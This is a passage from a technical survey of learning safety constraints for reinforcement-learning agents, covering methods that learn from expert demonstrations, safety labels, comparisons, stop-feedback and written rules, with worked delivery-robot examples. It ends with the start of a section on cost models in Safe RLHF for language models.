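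A grid works best when the rule depends on very few quantities. In one experiment, a robot had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05, and the algorithm recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration because it had to divide only one quantity, the slope, into steps. But a six-jointed arm needs a million cells with ten steps for each joint. Chou and colleagues call this poor scaling the method's largest shortcoming.

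### A game with one expert

Kim and colleagues avoid the grid by searching through a family of cost functions, which can be neural networks. They replace the sampling of better paths with ordinary constrained training. Their method is a game in which a policy player seeks the most reward under the current constraint, and a constraint player seeks a cost function that makes the policy look more dangerous than the expert. For a single task, the algorithm repeats two steps:

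1. Train a policy πᵢ under the current cost function cᵢ, with the limit set to the expert's own expected cost under cᵢ.
2. Choose the next cost function c to maximise the average of J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c) over all the policies trained so far, minus a regularisation term that keeps the choice from changing too abruptly.

Averaging over past policies keeps the algorithm from cycling. If the constraint player used only the latest policy, it could forbid the short route in one round and allow it again in the next, once the robot had stopped taking it. At the end, the algorithm keeps the cost function that performs best on validation data.

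Theorem 3.1 states that at least one of the cost functions found along the way is good. The policy trained under it satisfies

J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T

Here c* is the true cost function and T is the number of steps in a run. The *average regret* ε̄ measures how much better, per step, the constraint player would have done by always using the single cost function that was best in hindsight. In a run of 1,000 steps, an average regret of 0.001 means the robot's expected true cost is at most 1 above the expert's.

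The reward part holds because the limit equals the expert's own cost, so the expert always meets it. The best policy within the limit must therefore earn at least as much as the expert. For the safety part, suppose the policies kept incurring more true cost than the expert. The true cost function would then have scored well in hindsight, and the constraint player would have a large regret for not choosing it. Standard algorithms for this kind of repeated choice drive the average regret towards 0, so the average excess in true cost must shrink too.

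The expert doesn't have to be optimal. If a guide respects the rule but moves slowly, the robot can earn more reward than the guide and still be about as safe. But the true cost function must belong to the family that the algorithm searches, and the theorem doesn't account for errors from having only a few recordings. It also doesn't identify which round produced the good cost function. An equal mixture of the policies from all rounds meets the same bound, but the designers can't use that mixture as a constraint on a new task.

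An over-conservative constraint can also satisfy the theorem, just as it can satisfy the guarantee of Gaurav and colleagues. Kim and colleagues expect such a constraint when training rewards randomness, because the policy then occasionally visits every reachable place, including those the expert never visited.

### A game with several experts

With K tasks, the constraint player faces K policies, one for each reward function, and has to find one cost function for all of them. The algorithm becomes:

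1. For each task, train a policy under the current shared cost function, with a limit of 0.
2. Choose the next cost function to maximise the policies' total cost minus the experts' total cost, added up over all tasks. Consider only cost functions under which every expert has an expected cost of at most 0.

The last condition protects the third route. If all the recordings show deliveries to the old customer, the constraint player can assign that route any cost. Once the guides use the route to reach the new customer, a positive cost for it would put them above the limit, so the algorithm rejects that cost.

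The limit is now 0 instead of the expert's cost, because the designers will have no expert to measure on a new task. A limit of 0 can still permit some crossings, since Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1. To permit crossings on 30% of trips, the cost function can assign 0.7 to a trip with a crossing and −0.3 to every other trip. The average cost is then exactly 0 when the robot crosses on 30% of trips.

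### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the rule allows at most 30% of trips to take the short route, and the guides prefer the short route, then the long one. They take the short route on 30% of trips and the long route on 70%. This fits the true rule, but it also fits a rule that at least 70% of trips must take the long route. A second group prefers a third route to the long one, and takes the short route on 30% of trips and the third on 70%. This rules out the alternative, because the second group never takes the long route. If there is just one linear constraint, the two groups' choices identify it, just as two points determine a line.

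Larger problems need more experts. Lemma 3.2 in Kim and colleagues' paper requires one expert policy for each combination of state and action, so a 10-by-10 grid with five actions needs 500 experts with different goals. No expert policy may be a mixture of the others, and each must be limited by the constraint rather than by what is physically possible.

The lemma concludes that the true cost function is then unique except for its scale, but this is not quite right because the same constant can also be added to every cost. The lemma uses only the differences between experts' occupancy measures. Since every occupancy measure has the same total, adding a constant changes every expert's cost by the same amount and leaves the differences between their costs unchanged. The designers can remove this ambiguity by also requiring that the experts' cost equal the limit.

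A more important restriction is that the lemma never covers a hard constraint, because it excludes behaviour at the edge of what is physically possible. Guides who may never enter the work area are at that edge, since they spend zero time there, which is the minimum possible.

A robot needs a correct cost function only in the places its rewards might lead it, so Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal. Tasks similar to the recorded ones will usually lead the robot to similar places. Theorem 3.5 gives a guarantee for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. After enough tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the learned cost functions gives policies whose true cost on new tasks averages at most ε̄T + 3εT above the expert's and whose reward averages at most 2εT below it.

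The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions, but it also grows with (2T)²/ε². With 1,000 candidates, runs of T = 100 steps, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about two billion tasks, and the term 3εT still allows an excess cost of 3. The theorem explains why more tasks help, but designers can't use it to decide how many to record. It also covers only the average over tasks, so the robot may still be dangerous on a particular one.

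### What the game recovered

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task algorithm on the simulated Ant robot, with 20 demonstrations and either a speed limit or a straight boundary that the robot must not cross. The algorithm recovered the true constraint almost exactly when they restricted the search to linear functions of speed or position. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint was less accurate, but the robot earned more reward than the noisy expert and was equally safe.

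Kim and colleagues also compared their game-based algorithm with a modified version of the method of Chou and colleagues. On the boundary task, the modified method misplaced the boundary by 0.311, while the game had no measurable error. The policy trained under the misplaced boundary had a total true cost 1,958 higher than the expert's. On the speed task, the total true cost exceeded the expert's by 135 for the modified method and by 22 for the game. Sampling whole paths was infeasible with 30 dimensions and more than 1,000 steps, so Kim and colleagues replaced both the sampling and the integer program. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the original method performs on the small problems it was designed for.

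The multi-task experiment used a maze with walls that Ant could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal on the right-hand side. After one round, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks, and after more rounds the cost network had roughly recovered the walls.

A network trained on only one task predicted walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs didn't help either, because each network had learned to forbid corridors that only the other experts used. The shared network was trained on all ten experts together, so every corridor they used counted as safe in its training data.

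This is good evidence that the benefit comes from learning one constraint jointly, not just from having more recordings. But the researchers evaluated the policies on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so they didn't test whether the constraint would also work for a new goal in the maze, though the recovered walls suggest it would.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the same game. It uses the learned constraint to train a *control barrier function*, which control engineers use to keep a running system inside a safe region.

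### Staying between the demonstrations

Both methods require knowing what each expert was trying to achieve. Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), by Lindner and colleagues, works without this knowledge, but it requires a list of features on which the true costs depend and demonstrations from experts who stayed within the limits.

Suppose the features are the average seconds per delivery that a guide spends on the cycle path and on the pavement. The true limits are 4 and 2, but the designers don't know them. One group of guides avoids both surfaces, which puts it at (0, 0). A second group spends 4 seconds on the cycle path and none on the pavement, so it is at (4, 0). A third spends 2 seconds on the pavement and none on the cycle path, so it is at (0, 2).

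A robot that averages 1 second on each surface is at (1, 1). It could reach these totals by copying the cycle-path guides on a quarter of its deliveries, the pavement guides on half and the cautious guides on the remaining quarter. All three groups are safe, so the mixture is safe too. The costs depend only on the totals, so any other behaviour with totals of (1, 1) is equally safe, even if no guide drove that way.

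CoCoRL accepts every policy whose feature totals lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Every such policy is safe (Theorem 1). Each cost is a weighted sum of the features, so the cost of a policy in the hull is a weighted average of the experts' costs. If all of the experts' costs are within the limit, so is their average. The method doesn't require the experts to be good at their tasks or the designers to know how many rules there are.

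In this example the hull is a triangle, and the designers can describe it as an ordinary constraint:

(seconds on the cycle path) + 2 × (seconds on the pavement) ≤ 4

The point (1, 1) scores 3 and passes. The point (3, 1) scores 5, so CoCoRL rejects it, although it is within both true limits. The triangle CoCoRL accepts covers only half of the rectangle of safe policies. CPO or a Lagrangian method can train a robot under the learned constraint for any new reward.

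### When the hull is large enough

The hull grows as experts demonstrate more tasks. Theorem 3 describes how fast it grows when rewards depend linearly on the features and every expert is optimal. Under these conditions, the best safe policy for any reward lies at a corner of the true safe region, one of the rectangle's four corners in the example. CoCoRL loses reward on a new task only if nobody has demonstrated the corner where that task's best safe policy lies.

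If old and new tasks come from the same distribution, the probability of losing any reward is at most δ after

k ≥ log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V)

demonstrations, where V is an upper bound on the number of corners. Four corners and δ = 0.05 give 349 demonstrations. This allows for the least favourable mix of tasks. If all four corners are equally common, 11 are enough. With many features the worst case becomes hopeless, since the number of corners can grow roughly as the number of constraints to the power of half the number of features. Ten of each gives on the order of 100,000 corners and about 29 million demonstrations.

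Theorem 1 assumes exact totals, but designers have to estimate them from recorded runs. Theorem 5 gives the number of runs they need from each expert policy to keep every cost within ε of its limit with probability 1 − δ. The published formula is too optimistic. Its proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which depends on the squares of the amounts by which each run can change the estimate, but Lindner and colleagues left those amounts unsquared. The corrected requirement is

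n > log(mk/δ) / ( 2ε²(1 − γ)² )

for m constraints and k expert policies. The published version has 1 − γ to the first power and a factor for the number of features. That factor isn't necessary, because a step costs at most 1 however many features there are.

With 4 constraints, 100 expert policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the designers need about 45,000 runs of each policy at γ = 0.9 and about 4.5 million at γ = 0.99. With four features, the published formula gives 18,000 and 180,000, respectively.

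No human guide will repeat a delivery that often. The designers can instead accept only policies that would be in the hull for all possible true totals within the margins of error. With few recordings, however, there may be no such policies. The designers can also assume that every recorded run was safe by itself, which is reasonable for a hard rule but not for one that allows 30% of trips to cross the work area.

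### CoCoRL on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on the grids where their IRL methods had failed. Each grid had 100 cells, 20 possible goals and four constraints on how often the agent could visit ten restricted cells. They also compared it with a perfect form of imitation, which stores the experts' exact policies and picks the best one for each new reward.

Imitation did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the original goals and on new ones, but it became unsafe when the agent's movements changed. During the demonstrations, the agent made a random move 20% of the time. After the change, it always moved as intended, so the experts' old choices led to different cells. CoCoRL stayed safe because it trains a new policy whose totals lie within the hull in the new environment.

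The other experiment used the simulated car at the intersection. The features recorded how often the car broke the speed limit, came too close to another car, crashed or left the road. The true limits were 20% of steps for speeding, 20% for coming too close, 5% for crashing and 10% for leaving the road, so a car that crashed occasionally could still count as safe. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different preferences.

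CoCoRL stayed within the limits in all three versions of the test and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. In one version, all the demonstrations showed left or right turns, and the car then had to go straight. In another, the car learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. Perfect imitation beat CoCoRL on the original tasks, but imitation did much worse at going straight and was unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

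The policy search sometimes found no policy inside the hull, especially when there were few demonstrations. The car then defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. Every policy the search found inside the hull met the true limits.

### Whether the hull is too small

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the robot replay what experts have already done, so it can't generalise usefully and may do extremely badly on a new task. But Lindner and colleagues prove in their Corollary 1 that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, there is a set of rules that forbids it and still makes every demonstration optimal for some reward. For example, the true rule could be the one that describes the triangle, which forbids the point (3, 1), and the guides would have behaved in the same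 way.

How serious the objection is depends on the features. On the grids, the features recorded how often the agent took each action in each cell. Matching these totals means behaving like a mixture of the experts, and perfect imitation did as well as CoCoRL there until the environment changed. At the intersection, the car learned to go straight without any demonstrations of it, which contradicts the claim that CoCoRL can only replay demonstrations.

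But the car could do this only because the researchers had limited the features to the four hazards. Their full list of nine also included reaching the goal by going straight. That feature was 0 in every demonstration, so with the full list the hull would have excluded every policy that went straight. By leaving it out, the researchers in effect assumed that direction doesn't affect safety. If designers leave out a feature that does affect safety, Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that the learned policy is safe.

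Kim and colleagues also rely on extra knowledge, namely known rewards and a family of plausible cost functions. In the delivery example, if the designers know that each surface has a separate limit, they can prove from the recordings that these limits are at least 4 and 2, so (3, 1) is safe. But if the true rule is the triangle, the robot exceeds its limit by a quarter. CoCoRL is therefore the better choice when the designers can list the hazards but don't know how the rules combine them, while Kim and colleagues' game is better when they know the rewards and can defend their choice of family.

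### Choosing the next task to record

Designers who can ask for more demonstrations don't have to rely on either assumption, because they can record a task that rewards using both surfaces. If the guides on this task reach (4, 2), the hull grows to the full rectangle, which includes (3, 1).

The new recording would also show that some policies are unsafe, provided that the experts are optimal and their rewards are linear in the features. Lindner and colleagues prove that a policy must be unsafe if there is an expert whose reward it would exceed under every reward function that could explain that expert's behaviour. With demonstrations at all four corners of the rectangle, this applies to every policy whose first value exceeds 4 and whose second exceeds 2. The policy at (5, 1) could still be safe or unsafe, because the guides at (4, 2) may not have wanted more time on the cycle path. Lindner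 and colleagues suggest that such undecided policies could be used to choose further demonstrations.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) takes this active approach because existing methods may need many demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately. It builds on later work by Chou and colleagues that represents the constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its method samples several constraints that fit the demonstrations recorded so far. The designers know least about the constraint in the places where these samples differ.

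*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes states from which failure is unavoidable. Careful experts avoid these states as well as the failures themselves, whatever the task, so even a perfect choice of tasks doesn't show where the failures begin. To learn that, the designers need someone to tell them which outcomes are harmful.

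## Learning a constraint from human labels, comparisons and instructions

Suppose the robot tries routes in a simulator, and a guide watches the recordings and labels each trip safe or unsafe. This gives the designers examples of violations, which careful experts never provide. The guide also labels trips along the third route, so the designers no longer have to guess whether a rule forbids it.

The person labelling violations doesn't need to be able to do the task. Few people could steer a four-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a task, but most can see that it has knocked something over. The drawback is that the robot has to break the rule before anyone can label the violation, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

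### What each kind of feedback reveals

| Feedback | What the designers learn | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Label for one step | Whether that state and action is harmful | One judgement for every step |
| Label for a segment or a whole trip | Whether something went wrong, but not where | One judgement per trip, but many trips to find the harmful step |
| Comparison of two trips | Which trip was worse, but not whether either was acceptable | Two trips to watch for each judgement |
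| Stopping the robot | Roughly when the danger arose | Constant attention while the robot runs |
| Written rule | What to avoid, even in places the robot has never been | Little effort to write, but a lot of data to teach the robot what such rules mean |

A person who stops the agent is comparing a trip only with its own beginning, but a person asked for a comparison can be shown any two trips. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, if the reward is linear in known features, comparisons therefore narrow down an unknown reward function more than stops do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends using stops only to supplement other feedback, because they are infrequent and carry little information.

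Both works are about learning rewards. Stops are more useful than comparisons for learning a constraint, because they show that something was unacceptable. Comparisons alone can't show this, since the better of two trips may still be dangerous.

### Finding the unsafe step

Suppose the robot passes through five places: the depot, a bridge, the work area, a street corner and the customer's door. The guide labels the trip unsafe. Harm at any one of these places, or at any combination of them, would explain the label, so there are 31 possible explanations.

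If the robot repeats the trip but takes a side street instead of crossing the work area, and the guide labels the new trip safe, then crossing the work area must have made the earlier trip unsafe. Working out which steps led to a label is called *credit assignment*. It is harder for real robots, which rarely visit exactly the same state twice and can take a thousand steps in a run.

### Copying the label to every step

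*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state and action. The designers supply the cost limit. An evaluator watches a whole trip, which the algorithm divides into segments as short as a single step or as long as the entire trip. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if the robot was in an unsafe state at any point in it.

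A neural network estimates the probability p(s, a) that a step is safe. The probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of these values over its steps. Fitting this product to the labels didn't work, because the product shrinks towards zero over hundreds of steps, and the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

Chirra and colleagues therefore copied each segment's label to all of its steps and trained the network to classify the steps one by one. With enough data, the best estimate is

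p(s, a) = visits in safe segments / visits in all labelled segments

The learned cost is 1 if this score is below ½ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the guide labels ten whole trips. Three follow the five-step route through the work area, and seven avoid the work area. All ten use the bridge, but only one of the safe trips passes the corner.

| Step | Unsafe trips | Safe trips | Score | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
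| Depot | 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bridge | 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Work area | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corner | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Customer's door | 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The algorithm correctly forbids the work area, but it also forbids the corner, which is harmless but lies on the way out. More safe trips past the corner, or shorter segments, would correct this.

If the evaluator never makes a mistake and the labelled data cover every state and action, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost. This is because an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its score is always 0. Any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost.

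The errors can be severe early in training. If eight of the ten trips cross the work area, the depot scores 0.2 and looks unsafe too. Chirra and colleagues used labels for single steps in simulated driving because an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

### Choosing which trips to label

RLSF cycles through collecting trips, requesting labels only for the *novel* ones, retraining the cost network and improving the policy with PPO-Lagrangian. A trip is novel if it contains at least a set number of states that have never appeared in the labelled data. The network is most likely to be wrong in such states.

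Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so the algorithm converts each state into a short binary code that similar states usually share, and counts how often each code has appeared. As the policy stabilises, fewer trips are novel, so the number of label requests falls without a preset schedule. In a test with a budget of about 2,000 labelled trips and three random seeds, this method worked better than choosing trips at random or those where the network was least certain.

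### How RLSF compares with a known cost

The table shows five of the eleven benchmark tasks. A program that could read the true cost supplied the labels. The RLSF figures are averages over six seeds, while the figures for the known cost come from the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, so the comparison favours the known cost. The first three tasks have a limit of 0, and their safety figure is the share of steps with a violation. For Point Goal and Car Push, the safety figure is the total cost, with limits of 40 and 35 respectively.

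| Task | Labelled trips | Steps per label | Reward, known cost | Reward, RLSF | Safety, known cost | Safety, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 500 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1,000 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Push | 3,368 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

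Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF came within about 80% of the known-cost result on seven of the eleven tasks. It also clearly outperformed two methods that imitate good trips and avoid bad ones, even though those methods had labels for every trip.

In some tasks, the number of labelled trips understates the labelling work. A trip in Point Goal has 1,000 steps, each with its own label, so 7,892 trips require almost eight million labels, which have to come from a program because a person couldn't provide that many. Giving one label to a longer segment worked badly on this task because the robot touches obstacles only briefly, so an unsafe label makes many harmless steps look unsafe too. The 890 labels for Point Circle are a much more realistic number for a person to provide.

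The learned cost also transferred to another robot. The researchers learned it with Point, a simple robot, leaving out readings of the robot's own movement, and then used it to train the four-legged Doggo without new labels. On the Circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 and violated the constraint on 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when trained with the true cost. On the Goal task, it earned 1.20 with a cost of 37, compared with 1.45 and 41.

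Designers can offset the overestimated costs by raising the limit, which improved the results on Car Circle. But nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if designers raise the limit by more than the overestimate.

### How TraCeS assigns blame to each step

RLSF needs a known cost limit and a clear definition of an unsafe state. Sometimes people can judge only whether a whole trip was acceptable. For example, it is hard to define in advance when a car may briefly leave its lane to avoid a pothole. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) infers both the cost and the limit from such judgements. It assumes that once a trip has become unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again.

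Their network estimates the probability that a trip is still acceptable after T steps as a product:

P(still acceptable) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Each step t multiplies the probability by a factor qₜ between 0 and 1, and the cost of the step is −log qₜ. For the five-step trip, factors of 1, 1, 0.05, 1 and 1 give the step in the work area a cost of about 3 and the other four steps a cost of 0.

TraCeS fits the whole product to the labels, an approach Chirra and colleagues had found unstable. To keep training stable, it sums logarithms and caps the cost of a step at 7. In the ten-trip example, fitting the product would mark the corner as safe, because the safe trip past the corner pushes the corner's factor towards 1 and the work area already explains all the unsafe labels.

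The network also carries a summary of the trip so far, so it can assign a higher cost to the same step after a series of risky ones. But this memory also lets it assign the whole cost to the step at the customer's door instead of the crossing, and the product would be the same. Labels at checkpoints along the trip reduce this ambiguity because they show whether the trip had already become unacceptable by then. On the longer tasks, Low and colleagues used a label every 20 steps.

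The designers choose what share of trips must be acceptable, such as 90%. TraCeS then trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian to keep its expected total cost at or below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, meeting this limit guarantees that the average predicted probability of an acceptable trip is at least 0.9.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. If the network gives good trips a probability of 1 and bad trips 0.01, a bad trip has a cost of 4.6, so the policy can make one on only 2.3% of runs instead of 10%.

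To reduce the number of labels it needs, TraCeS collects them for the trips whose predicted cost is most uncertain relative to its size. It calculates this uncertainty from the distribution that its network predicts for the cost of each step.

### How well TraCeS works

Low and colleagues tested the method on twelve simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, and its average cost was below the limit on all of them. The table gives reward followed by cost for four of the tasks, averaged over eight seeds.

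| Task | Known cost (PPO-Lagrangian) | RLSF | TraCeS | Labelled trips, RLSF | Labelled trips, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

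TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks the researchers tested, and used fewer labelled trips on six. However, the labels showed whether the total cost so far had passed 25, while RLSF takes an unsafe label to mean that the segment itself contains an unsafe step. The comparison may therefore understate how well RLSF can perform.

The label counts also exclude the data used to pretrain both cost networks. Without this pretraining, TraCeS still stayed within the limit on all four tasks tested. It also stayed within the limit on all twelve tasks with only 1,000 labelled trips, though its reward on Walker2d fell from 2,211 to 1,657.

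TraCeS was less reliable when it had labels only at the end of each trip. With 5,000 of these labels, its average cost was 51 on HalfCheetah and 27 on AntRun, both above the limit, but it stayed within the limit on Ant and CarRun. Without checkpoint labels, the learned constraint is therefore likely to miss violations on some tasks.

### Learning from a supervisor who stops the robot

When a supervisor can stop the agent at any moment, the stops are ambiguous evidence of danger. A cautious supervisor may stop the agent well before any danger, while a distracted one may stop it too late or not at all. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) therefore model how likely a supervisor is to stop the agent, then use Bayes' rule to infer which states are dangerous.

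For example, suppose a robot is about to enter a street that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The supervisor stops the robot 80% of the time on dangerous streets and 5% of the time on safe ones. If the supervisor stops the robot, the probability that the street is dangerous rises to 64%. If the supervisor lets it continue, the probability falls to about 2%, so the robot also learns from not being stopped, provided the supervisor was paying attention.

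Poletti and colleagues report that their agent inferred the constraints effectively in a Safety Gym environment. For *Learning constraints from human stop-feedbacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti (2022) collected stop-feedback from 100 volunteers to check the model. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023) reports that the volunteers' feedback matched the model reasonably well.

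### Why a correct ranking can hide a violation

Comparisons are easier to give than numerical scores, but they show only differences in cost. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(a person prefers trip 1) = σ( C(trip 2) − C(trip 1) )

Here C is the learned cost of a trip, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to the cost of every trip leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore also uses safe and unsafe labels. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trip exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set to 0. Developers of chat systems train cost models on a similar combination of comparisons and labels.

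Even then, a network can get every comparison and label right but underestimate the average cost. Suppose nine trips have a true cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 50, because the robot hits a barrier and then one obstacle after another. The average is 5, which is above a limit of 4. The network might give the nine safe trips a cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of 2. Its ranking is correct and only the tenth trip is above 0, but the average is −0.7, so the policy seems safe.

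Li and colleagues address this by training the network to give unsafe trips a cost above 0 by a margin, which they call a dead zone. With a margin of 10, the tenth trip might get a cost of 12, which raises the average to 0.3, so the violation is detected. They prove that the margin makes high predicted costs more common, but not that the predictions match the true costs. If disasters happened on one trip in twenty and had a true cost of 100, the same predictions would average −0.35, and the violation would again be missed.

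Li and colleagues also encourage predicted costs to vary between trips, because a policy learns little from a cost that is nearly the same everywhere. They report that their method is safer and earns higher rewards than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. The designers still have to choose the margin, and neither comparisons nor labels directly show how much worse a disaster is than a minor violation.

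### Teaching the robot what a written rule means

An agent may not need examples of each violation if someone can put the rule into words. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark called HazardWorld to test this. Crowdworkers wrote 984 rules for a grid world and 2,381 for simulated robots. Some rules limit how often the agent may enter a hazard, others set a minimum distance from one, and others forbid an action only after a certain event, such as walking on water after walking on grass.

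Their agent has two parts. An interpreter takes the rule and the agent's surroundings as input and predicts which nearby cells are forbidden and how many violations the rule permits. For rules that depend on past events, it also records where the agent has been. A policy network uses these predictions to choose actions. The researchers first trained the interpreter on data from a random policy, then trained the policy with the projection-based version of CPO, using the predicted costs.

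In the tests, the agent received new maps, new wordings of the rules and a different reward. In the grid world, collecting a key had earned 3 points but now lost 3. The agent continued to learn from the new reward but received no true costs. It earned up to 11 times more reward than existing approaches, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. It could also follow several rules at once by adding up their maps of forbidden cells.

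However, Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter on the true costs and limits, so somebody had to write a cost function for every rule in the training data. The test rules reworded the same set of constraints, so the experiment shows that an agent can recognise a familiar rule in new words, but does not show that it can follow a new kind of rule. A written rule also covers only what its author thought of, as the Claude Haiku 4.5 incident showed.

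### When the labeller is wrong

If a labeller misses a violation, the learned cost can be too low, so the robot may hurt someone. The cost can also be too high if the labeller flags harmless behaviour as a violation, and the robot then avoids that behaviour and earns less reward.

False alarms can be harder to correct during training than missed hazards. If the learned cost of a place is too low, the policy goes there and the evaluator has another chance to label it unsafe. If the cost is too high, the policy stays away and never collects the labels that would correct it. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason their policies became too cautious when they kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of feedback.

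But RLSF may not get another label after a missed violation, because it requests labels only for novel trips. If the guide overlooks the robot's first crossing of the work area, later crossings may be too familiar for RLSF to request a label. To reduce this risk, the designers could also request labels for a random sample of familiar trips. Once the robot is at work and nobody labels its trips, a missed violation can go uncorrected until somebody gets hurt.

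Whole-trip labels make RLSF especially sensitive to false alarms. Suppose 30% of a large number of trips cross the work area. The work area's score is the share of these crossings that the guide misses, so it looks safe only if the guide misses at least half. The depot's score is the share of all trips that the guide labels safe. If the guide catches every crossing but also wrongly flags 30% of the safe trips, the depot's score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the one-half threshold. The algorithm then forbids the depot and every other place that all the trips visit.

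This calculation assumes the guide's mistakes are random. If a wall hides part of the work area from the camera, the guide may miss every crossing there, and more labels will not help.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with random label errors in both directions. With 10% of labels wrong, the average cost stayed below 25 on three of four tasks. On Hopper, it rose from 18 to 34 with 5% wrong and reached 49 at 20%. On AntRun, the cost changed little, but the reward fell from 494 to 310 at 20%. Because they flipped labels in both directions at once, the test doesn't show how much each kind of error contributed to these changes.

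They also ran a small test with a human labeller. The simulated HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps, with no other reward, and each method learned from 100 labelled trips per seed. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs with TraCeS and 15 of 30 with RLSF. This difference is too small to show which method works better with human labels, and all the other results for both methods use simulated labels.

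## Learned cost models in the training of language models

Like the robot's designers, developers of language models can learn a constraint from comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels. People read pairs of replies, judge which is more harmful and mark whether each is acceptable. A neural network, called the cost model, learns from these judgements and then scores new replies while the language model trains.

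### One prompt and one response

In the CMDP for a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the response. Helpfulness is the reward and harmfulness is the cost. The policy is the language model, which gives every possible response a probability.

In most of this work, a run ends after a single response, so there is nothing to discount. The occupancy measure is how often users send a prompt multiplied by how likely the model is to give a particular response to it. A limit on expected cost therefore limits the average cost over all prompts.

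The model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training algorithms usually treat each token as a separate action. The scores for helpfulness and harm arrive only at the last token, because they apply to the whole response.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on people's judgements, often uses one reward model that predicts which of two responses people prefer overall. If one response explains how to commit a crime and the other refuses, the labellers have to weigh the extra help against the harm.

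In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they did not have to weigh one against the other. The labelling scheme came from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

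Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

Dai and colleagues trained the reward model R on the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley–Terry model. For a pair in which people found y₁ more helpful than y₂, the loss is

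−log σ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) )

The cost model C has a similar term for the harm rankings, where y₁ is now the more harmful response, and two more terms for the safety labels:

−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(y₂) )

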